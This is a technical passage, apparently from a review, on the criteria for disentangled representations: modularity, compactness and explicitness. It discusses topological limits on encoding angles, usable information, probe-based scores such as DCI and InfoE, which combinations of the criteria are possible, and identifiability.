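Half a turn later, g has the opposite sign but the same size, because f(θ + 360°) = f(θ). Since g is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point two opposite orientations have the same latent value, so no decoder can distinguish them using this latent alone. A single real latent must therefore either be discontinuous or give some different orientations the same value.

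An ordinary neural network computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump. It must pass quickly through all the intermediate values as θ crosses some narrow range, and the decoder turns those values into wrong orientations. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) studies this failure in autoencoders. An autoencoder trained to compress a circle into its angle maps some neighbouring points far apart and always reconstructs some region of the training data poorly, even when the number of latents equals the true dimension of the data. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) states the general condition that an encoder can be continuous, one-to-one and continuously invertible only if the latent space has the same topology as the data.

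Eastwood and Williams (2018) tested trained models on images of teapots whose azimuth, or horizontal viewing angle, ran through a full circle. InfoGAN spread azimuth over three of its ten latents. Two resembled scaled sine and cosine functions of the angle, and the third resembled a step function. The forest-based completeness score for azimuth was 0.59, while the other four factors scored between 0.91 and 0.96. A factor spread evenly over two of ten latents would score 0.70, and over three, 0.52. The other models used more latents for azimuth. The variational autoencoder scored 0.44, but a forest recovered the angle from its code with an error of 0.14, against 0.25 for InfoGAN. InfoGAN's code was therefore more compact but less informative about azimuth, although a comparison of two models cannot show that the compactness was the cause.

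This argument rules out requiring one real-valued latent for every factor, but it does not apply to factors that vary along a line, such as size or brightness. Another remedy is to keep one latent per factor and give the latent for a circular factor a circular range. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) tested this on images of an L-shaped block that varied in orientation and colour, both circular, using one circular latent for each. A variational autoencoder learned a continuous one-to-one map in only 1 of 15 runs, and a variant called GF-VAE did so in 7. Two ordinary latents per circular factor are therefore the more practical choice for now, and how easily a linear probe can read an angle from them is a question about explicitness.

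### Redundancy in training and complicated factors

Ridgeway and Mozer also object that forcing a network to find a minimal code may leave training stuck in a poor solution, because there are so few good ones. Redundancy makes many more codes equally acceptable. For example, with ten latents and five factors, there are 30,240 ways to give each factor one latent and leave the other five latents unused. If instead every latent carries exactly one factor and each factor has at least one latent, there are about 5.1 million arrangements.

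A larger number of acceptable solutions does not by itself make any of them easier to reach, and Ridgeway and Mozer did not test the claim. They used 22 latents for the seven factors of their game characters and 20 for the three factors of their toys, without comparing these with smaller codes. If the claim is right, it supports giving the network spare latents during training, but the finished code need not keep them all, because duplicates could be removed afterwards.

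Carbonneau and colleagues add that some factors, such as facial expression or the phonetic content of speech, are too complicated for one dimension. Whether this is a problem depends on the list of factors, as modularity did. A researcher could replace "facial expression" with simpler factors, such as mouth opening and eyebrow height, and ask for one latent for each. But if expression is a single factor with several continuous dimensions, one continuous latent cannot hold it without loss, just as it could not hold both size and colour. If expression is a label with a few categories, one latent can store the category's number without loss, although the order of the numbers would be arbitrary and values between 2 and 3 might mean nothing. The argument for allowing several latents per factor is therefore strong for factors with several continuous dimensions and weaker for labels.

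A limit on what each latent can store has a similar effect. The quantized model of Hsu and colleagues allows ten values per latent, but some factors in their datasets have up to 40. The model used several latents for each of these factors. A factor with 40 values needs at least two, so requiring one latent per factor would make this model lose information.

Modularity and compactness also conflict in any code with more active latents than factors, because at least one factor must have several latents if no latent is to be shared. This is why Hsu and colleagues rank modularity above compactness, as does *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024). The conflict is a reason to rank compactness lower, but not to stop measuring it.

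### The case for one latent per factor

The most direct argument for compactness is that people can interpret a compact code, as even Ridgeway and Mozer grant. If only one latent tracks size, a researcher can plot that latent against size and see the whole relation.

How much legibility a code loses when a factor is spread over several latents depends on the kind of spreading. Copies reduce legibility only a little, because any one of them can be read alone. Parts have to be read together, which is manageable for a sine and a cosine. These two can be exactly a code in parts. For example, if an object faces only 45°, 135°, 225° or 315°, the sign of the sine gives one bit about its direction and the sign of the cosine gives the other. Joint storage is much less legible, because a plot of any single latent against the factor shows nothing. A column score that treats these three cases alike is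 a poor measure of legibility.

Compactness also lets a user control each factor through a single latent. To make the disc larger, a user changes the size latent and leaves the others alone. If the code holds two copies of size, changing only one produces a pair that never occurred in the decoder's training, such as "large" in one latent and "small" in the other. The same happens with an angle encoded as a sine and cosine if the user changes only the sine, because the pair no longer lies on the unit circle. Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, where several entries of a very long code share one concept, raises a related difficulty. A user can still control a factor spread over several latents by knowing which latents belong to it and how they move together. This is easy with two latents but may be too difficult to be useful with fifty.

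The third reason comes from the theory of nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which replaces the mixing matrix of ICA with a nonlinear function g that the encoder has to invert. Under the usual definition of success, given by Hsu and colleagues, applying g and then the encoder must only reorder the sources and apply a separate invertible function to each. Every source then has exactly one latent, so the code is perfectly compact. Mutual information suits this standard well because an invertible change to a latent does not alter it.

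But the definition assumes that there are as many latents as sources and that each source is a single number. Under those assumptions, as in linear ICA, a modular code that retains every source is automatically compact. The theory does not cover whether a code with more latents than sources should also be compact. Recovering the sources is also hard, because without further assumptions many different sets of independent latents fit the same data. Compactness is a necessary check on a claim to have recovered the sources one by one, but it is less clearly required when the goal is only to keep the factors apart.

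### A subspace for each factor

Higgins and colleagues take a middle position. In their 2018 definition, each factor has a subspace of the code, of any dimension, and changes to other factors leave that subspace alone. They define the factors through transformations. Let G be the group of all the changes that can happen to the world, and suppose that it splits into independent groups G₁, …, Gₙ, one for each kind of change. The code space Z must then split in the same way,

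$$Z = Z_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus Z_n$$

so that G_i acts on Z_i and on no other part. Z_i may have one dimension or several.

Their example is an object on a grid. It can move horizontally or vertically, and it reappears on the opposite side when it leaves the grid. Its colour moves in steps around a circular scale. With N steps in each cycle, one code uses six latents:

$$\left( \cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{N},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi y}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi y}{N},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi c}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi c}{N} \right)$$

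A step to the right rotates the first pair by 360/N degrees and leaves the other four latents unchanged. Higgins and colleagues trained a model, CCI-VAE, on such a world, and it learned roughly one latent each for x, y and colour. They accept this compact code as an approximate example of disentanglement, but it does not preserve the world's cyclic structure. When the object leaves the right edge and reappears on the left, the x latent has to cross its entire range.

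Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement in a way that gives three-dimensional orientation a single subspace of several dimensions, rather than treating rotations about the x, y and z axes as three factors. These rotations are not independent changes, because a quarter turn about x followed by one about y leaves an object in a different orientation from the same turns in the opposite order. Requiring a separate latent for each axis would therefore impose a split that the transformations do not have.

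This settles some arguments about the list of factors, but only once someone has chosen how to split the group, and there may be more than one way to do so. A cycle of six positions can be treated as one factor, or as a cycle of two combined with a cycle of three. If two latents store the remainders after dividing the position by 2 and by 3, they encode one factor spread over two latents under the first choice and two compact factors under the second. Higgins and colleagues mistakenly use a cycle of four as their example, but a cycle splits in this way only if its length is a product of numbers with no common factor. They assume that a useful split is given and leave finding one to later work.

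The definition is also looser than modularity in one respect, because the subspaces need not line up with individual latents. A code with latents size + colour and size − colour satisfies the definition, since each factor moves the code along its own diagonal, but it is not modular, because both latents respond to both factors. To guarantee modularity, the definition must also require each subspace to consist of whole latents.

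The definition also sets no upper limit on dimension, so a code with ten copies of size satisfies it as well as a code with one. It avoids the objection about angles by dropping the compactness requirement altogether. A smaller change would be to compare the number of latents used for a factor with the smallest number that can represent it continuously, which is one for size and two for an angle. By that standard, the sine and cosine in InfoGAN's code are acceptable, and only the third latent, the step function, is surplus.

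## Explicitness and linear readout

Explicitness depends on how much computation it takes to recover a factor from the whole code, regardless of how many latents the readout uses. Unlike modularity and compactness, it does not depend on which latents carry the factor.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use an opponent's intercepted, encrypted messages to illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An analyst who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing from them, so in the terms used here they are informative but not explicit.

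### Usable information

Xu and colleagues make the amount of information depend on who is doing the predicting. Let V be a set of permitted predictors, such as all the linear ones. Each predictor f takes in the code z and gives a probability for every value of the factor v. The usable information is the amount by which the code lowers the best average log loss that any predictor in V can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(v \mid z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](v)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(z \to v) = H_{\mathcal V}(v \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(v \mid z)$$

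The symbol ∅ stands for a predictor that does not receive the code as input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict the mean of a Gaussian with a suitable fixed variance, usable information equals the variance explained by linear regression, which is R² before division by the total variance. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that measures what a code adds when the predictor already has another variable.

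Processing a code can never raise its mutual information with a factor, but it can raise the usable information. In the earlier code, the disc is large when the two latents have the same sign. If each latent is +1 or −1 at random, the code has one bit of mutual information with size but no linear usable information about it. Adding a third latent that stores the product of the two leaves the mutual information unchanged but raises the linear usable information to one bit. Xu and colleagues view representation learning in the same way, with an encoder that cannot add information about a label to the pixels but can make the label much easier to predict.

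### A ranking of probes

In the supplement to their 2018 paper, Ridgeway and Mozer describe a ranking of probes by simplicity that they find implicit in the literature. The simplest probe compares one latent with a threshold, as in "the disc is large if latent 1 is above 0.5". A more complex probe compares a weighted sum of all the latents with a threshold. Probes that require several such comparisons to hold at once are more complex still, as in "the disc is medium-sized if latent 1 is above 0.3 and below 0.7".

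The ranking depends on which operations count as basic. A Gaussian classifier fits a bell-shaped distribution to the codes for each value, so it can pick out the medium discs without combining any rules. Decision trees are also hard to rank. Each split uses the simplest operation, a threshold on one latent, but a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a series of steps, whereas a single weighted sum can define it exactly.

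Ridgeway and Mozer also require that the probe recover the factor precisely. Eight of their sixteen example codes are noisy, and none of those eight counts as explicit, even where a straight line would separate the factor's values as well as any probe could. Their criterion therefore depends both on whether the information is present and on how easily it can be recovered.

### Three scores from a single probe

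Ridgeway and Mozer's score applies to factors with discrete values. For each value they train a logistic regression on the whole code to distinguish that value from all the others, such as red discs from discs of any other colour. They grade each classifier by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen red disc above a randomly chosen disc of another colour. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If factor i has K_i values, the score is

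$$\text{explicitness} = \frac{1}{\sum_i K_i} \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \text{AUC}_{ik}$$

A factor with many values can dominate this average because each value contributes one term. In one dataset of toy photographs, toy type had 50 values and camera elevation and azimuth had two each, so toy type supplied 50 of the 54 terms.

For DCI informativeness, Eastwood and Williams originally reported the probe's root-mean-square error, so lower was better. The 2022 version subtracts the loss from 1:

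$$I = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i (1 - L_i)$$

Joshi and colleagues give L_i = 1 − R² as an example, which makes I the average R². On that scale the 2018 errors look less severe. The variational autoencoder's error for the teapot's elevation was 0.60 with a lasso probe (an R² of 0.64) and 0.09 with a random forest (an R² of 0.99). Elevation runs along a line, so its topology did not force the model to encode it nonlinearly.

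Changing the probe in DCI also changes the importance table, and with it the other two scores. The same autoencoder's disentanglement was 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with the forest. Hsu and colleagues avoid this in InfoMEC by computing modularity and compactness from mutual information and using a probe only for explicitness. Their score, InfoE, is the usable information for linear predictors as a fraction of the uncertainty without the code:

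$$\text{InfoE} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \frac{I_{\mathcal V}(z \to v_i)}{H_{\mathcal V}(v_i \mid \varnothing)}$$

For a continuous factor, explicitness is the R² of a linear regression. For a discrete factor, Hsu and colleagues use logistic regression and its log loss. They fit the probes without regularisation and score them on the same sample. This matters little with 10,000 images and short codes, but it would inflate the score of a code with thousands of latents.

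InfoE and forest-based informativeness ranked models similarly in the 2023 experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but they could differ sharply on a single model. On the synthetic dataset Shapes3D, a plain autoencoder and a β-VAE had almost the same InfoE, 0.98 and 0.99, but their forest-based scores were 0.82 and 0.99. The autoencoder's DCI disentanglement was only 0.11, against 0.61 for the β-VAE, so its latents probably mixed the factors in a way that a weighted sum could undo but a tree could not easily undo. A forest can therefore miss information that a linear probe finds, even though the forest is nonlinear.

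### The loss-capacity curve

Eastwood and colleagues replaced the single probe with a series. They train probes of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T, such as forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plot the test loss ℓ_t of each. Informativeness depends only on the lowest point of this curve. Explicitness depends on the area between the curve and the level of that lowest point, up to the capacity κ_{t*} at which the code reaches it:

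$$\text{AULCC} = \sum_{t=2}^{t^*} \left( \frac{\ell_{t-1} + \ell_t}{2} - \ell_{t^*} \right) (\kappa_t - \kappa_{t-1})$$

$$E = 1 - \frac{\text{AULCC}}{\tfrac{1}{2} (\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_b - \ell_{\min})}$$

Here ℓ_b is the loss of a baseline, such as guessing the average, and ℓ_min is the best possible loss, usually zero. The denominator is the area of the triangle formed when the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline at the smallest capacity to the best possible loss at the largest, so a code with this loss curve scores 0. A code that reaches its lowest loss with the smallest probe scores 1. The score is negative if the loss stays high until the probes are nearly at full capacity.

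Suppose networks with 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 hidden units have losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a baseline of 1 and a best possible loss of 0. On a logarithmic scale, the four steps in capacity are equal and can each count as one unit. The area is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, the triangle is 2, and E is 0.80. If capacity is instead the number of hidden units, the first two steps are 6 and 24 units long. The area is then 4.2, the triangle is 255, and E is 0.98.

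The same probes with the same losses can therefore give quite different scores. Eastwood and colleagues compared the two kinds of scale in 2022 and found essentially the same ranking of their codes, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes. E can be used to rank codes within one set-up, but a value means little without the capacity scale.

E should also be interpreted together with informativeness. The formula subtracts the code's own lowest loss, so a code with no information about the factor has an area of zero and gets the highest score, 1. Less extreme cases occurred in the 2022 experiments with neural-network probes on MPI3D-Real, a set of photographs of a robot arm. Copies of the true factors with added noise had an E of 0.99 and an informativeness of 0.89, while a variational autoencoder had an E of 0.71 and an informativeness of 0.99. The autoencoder's code contained more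 information about the factors, but recovering it took larger networks.

A series of probes can also reveal information that a linear probe misses. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for analysing latent representations, includes a test on controlled datasets in which a linear probe predicted some labels perfectly. On harder labels, accuracy rose from 0.11 with the linear probe to 0.44 with a five-layer network, so a researcher who had used only the linear probe might well have concluded that the code did not contain those labels.

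### Four values on a line or a square

Suppose a factor has four equally common values, which a single latent stores as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score uses one classifier per value. With one latent, a logistic regression can only rank the codes in ascending or descending order. This is enough to separate the 1s from the rest perfectly, and likewise the 4s, so the AUC for each is 1. For the 2s, the best ranking puts them above the 3s and 4s but below the 1s. It orders two out of three pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 2/3. The AUC for the 3s is also 2/3, so the average over the four values is 0.83.

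Two latents that are each 0 or 1 can place the four values at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate any corner from the other three, so all four areas are 1. This is the code in parts, whose mutual information gap is 0, so a code can become more explicit by becoming less compact. Ridgeway and Mozer use these two codes in their supplement, where they write only that "one might argue" that the second is more explicit.

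Their caution is justified, because the result depends on testing each value against the rest. With ten equally spaced values on the line, the average falls to 0.78, and it approaches 0.75 as the number of values grows. A latent that copies size exactly would therefore get a mediocre score for explicitness if size had many values. Linear regression, which treats size as a number, recovers it from the same latent with an R² of 1.

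Logistic regression can separate all the values on the line if it is multinomial, meaning that it computes one weighted sum per value and picks the largest. The sums kz − k²/2, for k from 1 to 4, are enough. At z = 2 they are 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, so the regression correctly picks the second value. Larger weights push the probability of the correct value towards 1, so InfoE with this type of regression would approach 1 for the line as well as for the square.

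### An angle as a number and as a direction

A similar reversal occurs with an angle θ that is uniform between −π and π and a code that stores sin θ and cos θ. Suppose a linear probe has to predict θ as a number. The cosine does not help, because it is the same for θ and −θ. The covariance of θ with sin θ is 1 and the variance of sin θ is 1/2, so the best prediction is 2 sin θ, which has a variance of 2. The variance of θ is π²/3, and therefore

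$$R^2 = \frac{2}{\pi^2 / 3} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

Some of the errors are very large. For an object at 179°, the probe predicts about 2°.

If the task is instead to recognise a range of directions, the same code is perfectly explicit. A direction lies within an angle w of some central direction φ exactly when

$$\cos\varphi \cos\theta + \sin\varphi \sin\theta > \cos w$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the two latents, so a single linear rule can separate any arc from the rest of the circle, including an arc that crosses the point where the angle jumps from π to −π.

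The table compares the codes under both tasks. It numbers the corners in order around the square and divides the circle into four equal arcs, starting at the jump.

| Code | Mean AUC, each value or arc against the rest | R², factor as a number |
|---|---|---|
| Four values on a line | 0.83 | 1 |
| Four values on a square | 1 | 0.80 |
| Angle in one latent | 0.83 | 1 |
| Sine and cosine | 1 | 0.61 |

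These figures help interpret Eastwood and Williams's linear results for the teapot's azimuth. An R² of 0.61 corresponds to an error of 0.63 on their scale. The variational autoencoder had an error of 0.61, about what an exact sine and cosine would give. InfoGAN's error was 0.48, which is lower than any weighted sum of a sine and cosine can achieve. The likely reason is its third azimuth latent, which resembled a step function. A latent that shows only which half of the range the angle is in explains 75% of the variance, for an error of 0.50.

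InfoGAN's linear score appears to have benefited from a latent that reproduces the artificial jump in the numbering. A fairer probe would predict the sine and cosine as two targets, or classify arcs, since neither task depends on where the numbering starts.

### Does explicit have to mean linear?

Ridgeway and Mozer's linear standard rests on the weighted sums that the next layer of a neural network computes. Neuroscientists similarly often call information "explicit" if one plausible further stage of neural processing can extract it, according to *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of ideas about representation across several fields. Signals from the retina carry an object's identity, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder can recover it.

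A linear probe also takes little compute to train and has little capacity to derive the factor by itself. With a strong enough probe, even raw pixels would count as an explicit code, so any test of explicitness has to limit the probe somehow.

Circular factors were one reason Eastwood and Williams preferred nonlinear probes. Another was that a linear probe's error partly measures how well the model has disentangled the factors. The error does not reflect every kind of entanglement, though, because a linear probe can undo any invertible linear mixing. When Eastwood and colleagues mixed the seven factors of MPI3D-Real in nearly equal proportions, linear probes still recovered them almost perfectly, while the disentanglement score was only 0.13 with neural-network probes.

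For continuous factors, linearity depends on how the factor is measured as well as on the code. A latent that stores the radius of the disc is perfectly linear in size if "size" means radius, but if it means area and the radius is uniform between zero and some maximum, the R² of a linear fit drops to 0.94. The images do not determine which of the two is the factor, so requiring linearity in the definition would make a code's explicitness depend on how someone labelled the data.

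A linear probe's failure is also only weak evidence that a representation lacks the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, describes a nonlinear kernel probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

Explicitness depends on what will use the code, and this is the best reply to both camps. Baker and colleagues point out that linear decoding can be too strict a model of the brain, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, and also too lenient, because each neuron connects to few others and cannot form arbitrary weighted sums. For example, the linearly mixed factors of MPI3D-Real had an explicitness of 1.00 with neural-network probes and 0.72 with random forests. Hsu and colleagues chose linear predictors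 for InfoE but allow others for particular needs. The definition should therefore require only a simple readout, and researchers should report the class of probe with each score. A linear probe is a sensible default for a code that feeds a neural network or a linear classifier.

A successful linear readout does not show that the encoder has learned the factors. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two factors through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both factors almost perfectly. Weighted sums of enough random nonlinear functions can approximate nearly every smooth function of the factors, including the factors themselves.

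Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also run the regression in reverse and measure how much of the code's variance the factors explain linearly. In an untrained network with 1,024 units, the factors explained about 20% of the variance. In networks of the same size trained to report the factors, they explained 78%, or 99% when the training also penalised large weights. The forward R² was close to 1 in every case.

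In practice, width alone is not always enough for accurate linear readout. Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained vision model with 768 features, on drawn scenes with 12 object positions as the factors. A linear probe predicted the positions from the features with a forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for an untrained copy, even after they tuned the copy's probe. Predicting the features from the positions gave a reverse R² of only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy, so most of the variation in the pretrained features was not a linear function of the positions.

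The reverse test is also linear and can mislead in the same way as the forward one. If a code consists of the exact sine and cosine of an angle, a linear fit from the angle's numerical value explains only 30% of the code's variance, even though the code contains nothing except the angle. A low reverse score also does not make a code less explicit. Random features that let a linear classifier recover the factors serve it as well as learned ones, at least on images like those in its training set. On new kinds of images, the readout may get worse. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on DINOv3 features from scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another, the average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

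## Which combinations of the three are possible

Seven of the eight combinations of modularity, compactness and explicitness can occur. The exception is a code that is fully compact and fully linearly explicit but not modular.

This section uses strict versions of the criteria so that each combination is either possible or impossible. Modularity is already strict, because it requires each latent to depend on at most one factor. A code is compact here if, for each factor, one latent holds all the code's information about that factor and the other latents together hold none. It is explicit if each factor equals a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, so that linear regression predicts it with an R² of 1.

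Let a and b be independent factors, each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Some of the codes below scramble these values with a function s, where s(0) = 1, s(1) = 3, s(2) = 0 and s(3) = 2. A lookup table can recover a from s(a), but the two have zero correlation, so a linear probe cannot use s(a) to predict a.

| Modular | Compact | Explicit | Code | R² for a | R² for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
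| Yes | Yes | Yes | Identity: (a, b) | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Scrambled: (s(a), s(b)) | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Duplicated: (a, a, b, b) | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | Scrambled and duplicated: (s(a), s(a), s(b), s(b)) | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Impossible | – | – |
| No | Yes | No | Packed: 4a + b | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| No | No | Yes | Rotated: (a − b, a + b) | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | No | Scrambled and rotated: (s(a) − s(b), s(a) + s(b)) | 0 | 0 |

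In the rotated code, half the sum of the two latents is a and half their difference is b.

Each of the seven codes assigns different values to all sixteen pairs (a, b), so none loses information. All seven are therefore informative in the sense of *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), which treats informativeness as injectivity (different factor values are never encoded identically) or as the existence of a function that recovers the factors from the codes.

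*A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) separates modularity from recoverability more abstractly. It describes modular encoders as maps that respect the way separate factors combine into a product. This does not imply explicitness, so the paper adds a separate condition for it, which requires that some map undoes the encoder. Because that map can be arbitrarily complicated, the condition is closer to informativeness than to linear explicitness.

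### Why two factors cannot share a linear latent

Suppose that a single latent z holds both factors and that each is an exact linear function of it:

$$a = \alpha z + \beta, \qquad b = \gamma z + \delta$$

Because a varies, α is not zero, so z = (a − β)/α. Substituting this into the second equation gives

$$b = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}(a - \beta) + \delta$$

Suppose a code is fully compact and fully linearly explicit, and a and b are independent factors. If a and b shared a latent, knowing a would determine b, which contradicts their independence. Each factor therefore needs its own latent, and because a is a linear function of its latent, that latent depends only on a. Any additional latent must not respond to any factor. If it responded to a, then it and b's latent would together carry information about a, and the code would not be compact. Full compactness and full linear explicitness therefore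 imply modularity, however many latents the code has.

Nor can a code come close to the missing combination when the factors are uncorrelated. The R² between z and each factor is also the share of z's variance that the factor explains, and for uncorrelated factors these shares cannot add up to more than the whole:

$$R^2_a + R^2_b \le 1$$

The packed code reaches this limit, with an R² of 16/17 for a and 1/17 for b. Two uncorrelated factors that share their only latent therefore have an average R² of at most 0.5, and k such factors have an average of at most 1/k. If two factors have a correlation of r, the sum of their R² values can reach 1 + |r|, so with r = 0.8 the average can be as high as 0.9. On strongly correlated data, a code can therefore be compact and nearly explicit even when two factors share a latent.

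A similar argument works for linear classifiers. On a single latent, a linear classifier for a two-valued factor is a threshold. Two thresholds divide the line into at most three intervals, but two such factors have four combinations of values. If all four occur, at least one factor has no threshold that separates its values.

### Ridgeway and Mozer's sixteen codes

In their supplement, Ridgeway and Mozer judge sixteen sample codes, each with two latents, on the three criteria. Eight codes are exact, and the other eight are noisy copies of them. Half the codes represent two factors with two values each, drawn as the colour and shape of the plotted points, and half represent a single factor with four values. A code counts as explicit here if a linear classifier can separate the values.

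Two of the codes are explicit for colour only. If such codes count as not explicit, the verdicts are as follows.

| Modular | Compact | Explicit | Exact codes | Noisy codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 1 | 2 |

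The sixteen codes include every combination except the impossible one, a code that is compact and explicit but not modular. The closest example is compact and not modular, but a linear classifier can recover only colour from it, not shape. By the threshold argument, rearranging the points along the shared latent could not make both factors explicit.

The only exact code that is modular and compact but not explicit has four values on a line, and it would count as explicit if explicitness were tested with linear regression. The scrambled code is a safer example because it fails that test too.

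All six codes that are modular but not compact represent a single factor. Ridgeway and Mozer drew codes with only two latents, and a code of this kind needs at least three to represent two factors.

### Counting latents

A modular code is also compact if it has as many latents as factors and every factor affects at least one latent. Each latent in a modular code responds to at most one factor, so no two factors affect the same latent. With M factors and only M latents, each factor must therefore affect exactly one latent. Carbonneau and colleagues state this result in their review and warn that the converse does not hold.

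Adding a dead latent to the packed code gives (4a + b, 0), which has two latents for two factors and is still compact but not modular. Having equal numbers of latents and factors therefore doesn't make a compact code modular, because two factors can share a latent. A compact code with M factors and M latents must be modular if every latent also carries information about some factor, because the factors then have to cover all the latents and no two can share one.

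The original result can fail when there are extra latents. For example, the code (a, a, b) is modular but not compact, because two latents encode a. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* goes further and concludes from an inequality in its set-up that perfect modularity and perfect compactness cannot occur together. That holds only if the extra latents are active, since the code (a, b, 0), whose third latent is inactive, is both perfectly modular and perfectly compact.

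### Identifiability and perfect scores

*Identifiability* is a guarantee that a code recovers the true factors up to a stated kind of transformation. Theorists usually derive it in advance from assumptions about how the data arise. Matthes and colleagues, for example, characterise factors by how they act on the observed variables instead of by their distribution, so their approach does not depend on how often each factor value occurs. They call the identifiability of disentangled representations "still not fully understood".

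Eastwood and colleagues start with a learned code and known true factors. They ask which scores in their DCI-ES framework must be perfect for the code to count as having recovered those factors. The answer depends on how much ambiguity is acceptable. In the table, v stands for the factors, z for the latents and π for a reordering. The code has as many latents as factors.

| Recovery up to | Relation | Scores that must equal 1 | Example |
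|---|---|---|---|
| Order and sign | z_j = ±v_π(j) | D, C, I and E | Identity |
| Order and a separate invertible function for each factor | z_j = h_j(v_π(j)) | D, C and I | Scrambled |
| An invertible linear map | z = Av | I and E | Rotated |

The explicitness score E must come from a series of probes that begins with a linear one. If I and E are both 1, the linear probe already makes no errors.

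When D is 1, each latent has at most one non-zero entry in the importance table, and when C is 1, each factor has at most one. If both are 1 and there are as many latents as factors, the table must be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column. Each factor's probe then uses one latent that no other probe uses. If the probes are linear, each factor is a multiple of its latent, and the multiple must be 1 or −1 when both have the same variance. If the probes are nonlinear, each factor is some other function of its latent, and if that function is invertible, the factors are recovered up to a separate rescaling of each.

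If a linear probe predicts the factors v perfectly from the latents z, then v = Wz, apart from constants. When there are as many latents as factors, W is square, and it is invertible as long as no factor is a linear combination of the others. Then z = W⁻¹v, so the code recovers the factors up to a linear map. This argument does not use the importance table. It can fail when there are more latents than factors, as in the code (a, b, ab) for factors a and b, which is perfectly explicit although its last latent is not a linear function of a and b. Kutluozen and colleagues' reverse regression would detect such a latent.

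By the counting result, completeness (C) must be 1 whenever disentanglement (D) and informativeness (I) are, so requiring it separately is redundant. With exact linear readout, C could replace D instead, because compactness and linear explicitness together imply modularity. C cannot replace D when the probes are nonlinear, because a representation with one latent that encodes all the factors and one dead latent has C and I equal to 1 but D equal to 0.

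The importance measure must also satisfy a condition. A zero in the table has to mean that the probe's prediction does not depend on that latent. Lasso weights meet this condition, and so do forest importances, because a tree that never splits on a latent ignores it. Mutual information with single latents does not. Let a now be a coin flip and let b have two binary digits, b₁ and b₂, in the code

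$$z_1 = a, \qquad z_2 = 2b_1 + (b_2 \text{ XOR } a)$$

Latent 1 has one bit of information about a and none about b, while latent 2 has one bit about b and none about a. This table would get perfect scores for disentanglement and completeness under the DCI formulas, and a strong enough probe recovers both factors from the whole code. However, latent 2 changes whenever a does, and a table built from probes would show this because a probe needs both latents to recover b.

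Probes can also fail, by missing a factor that a latent encodes. With four-valued factors as before, suppose the code is (4a + b, b). A decision tree can find a from latent 1 alone and b from latent 2 alone, so the importance table is perfect, even though latent 1 also depends on b. Recovery fails because four values of latent 1 give the same a, so the function from latent 1 to a is not invertible. Mutual information would reveal the dependence on b, because latent 1 determines b as well. Researchers with discrete factors would benefit from computing both tables.

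The same failure cannot happen when the encoder is continuous and the factors vary independently over continuous ranges. Suppose latent 1 determines a. Each value of a at which latent 1 also varies with b then needs its own interval on the line, disjoint from the others. A line contains at most countably many disjoint intervals, so latent 1 can vary with b at only countably many of a's uncountably many values, and continuity rules out those exceptions.

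### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* divides disentanglement differently, into two properties of a generator, a model that turns latents into images. A latent is *consistent* with a factor if holding the latent fixed keeps the factor fixed, whatever the other latents do. It is *restricted* to a factor if changing that latent alone changes no other factor. Pair latent i with factor i, and let v_i(z) be the value of factor i in the image generated from z. The two conditions are

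$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_i(z_i, z_{\setminus i}) - v_i(z_i, z'_{\setminus i}) \big\|^2 = 0 \quad \text{(consistency)}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_{\setminus i}(z_i, z_{\setminus i}) - v_{\setminus i}(z'_i, z_{\setminus i}) \big\|^2 = 0 \quad \text{(restrictiveness)}$$

The subscript \i means everything except i, and the prime marks a second draw, given the latents that stay fixed.

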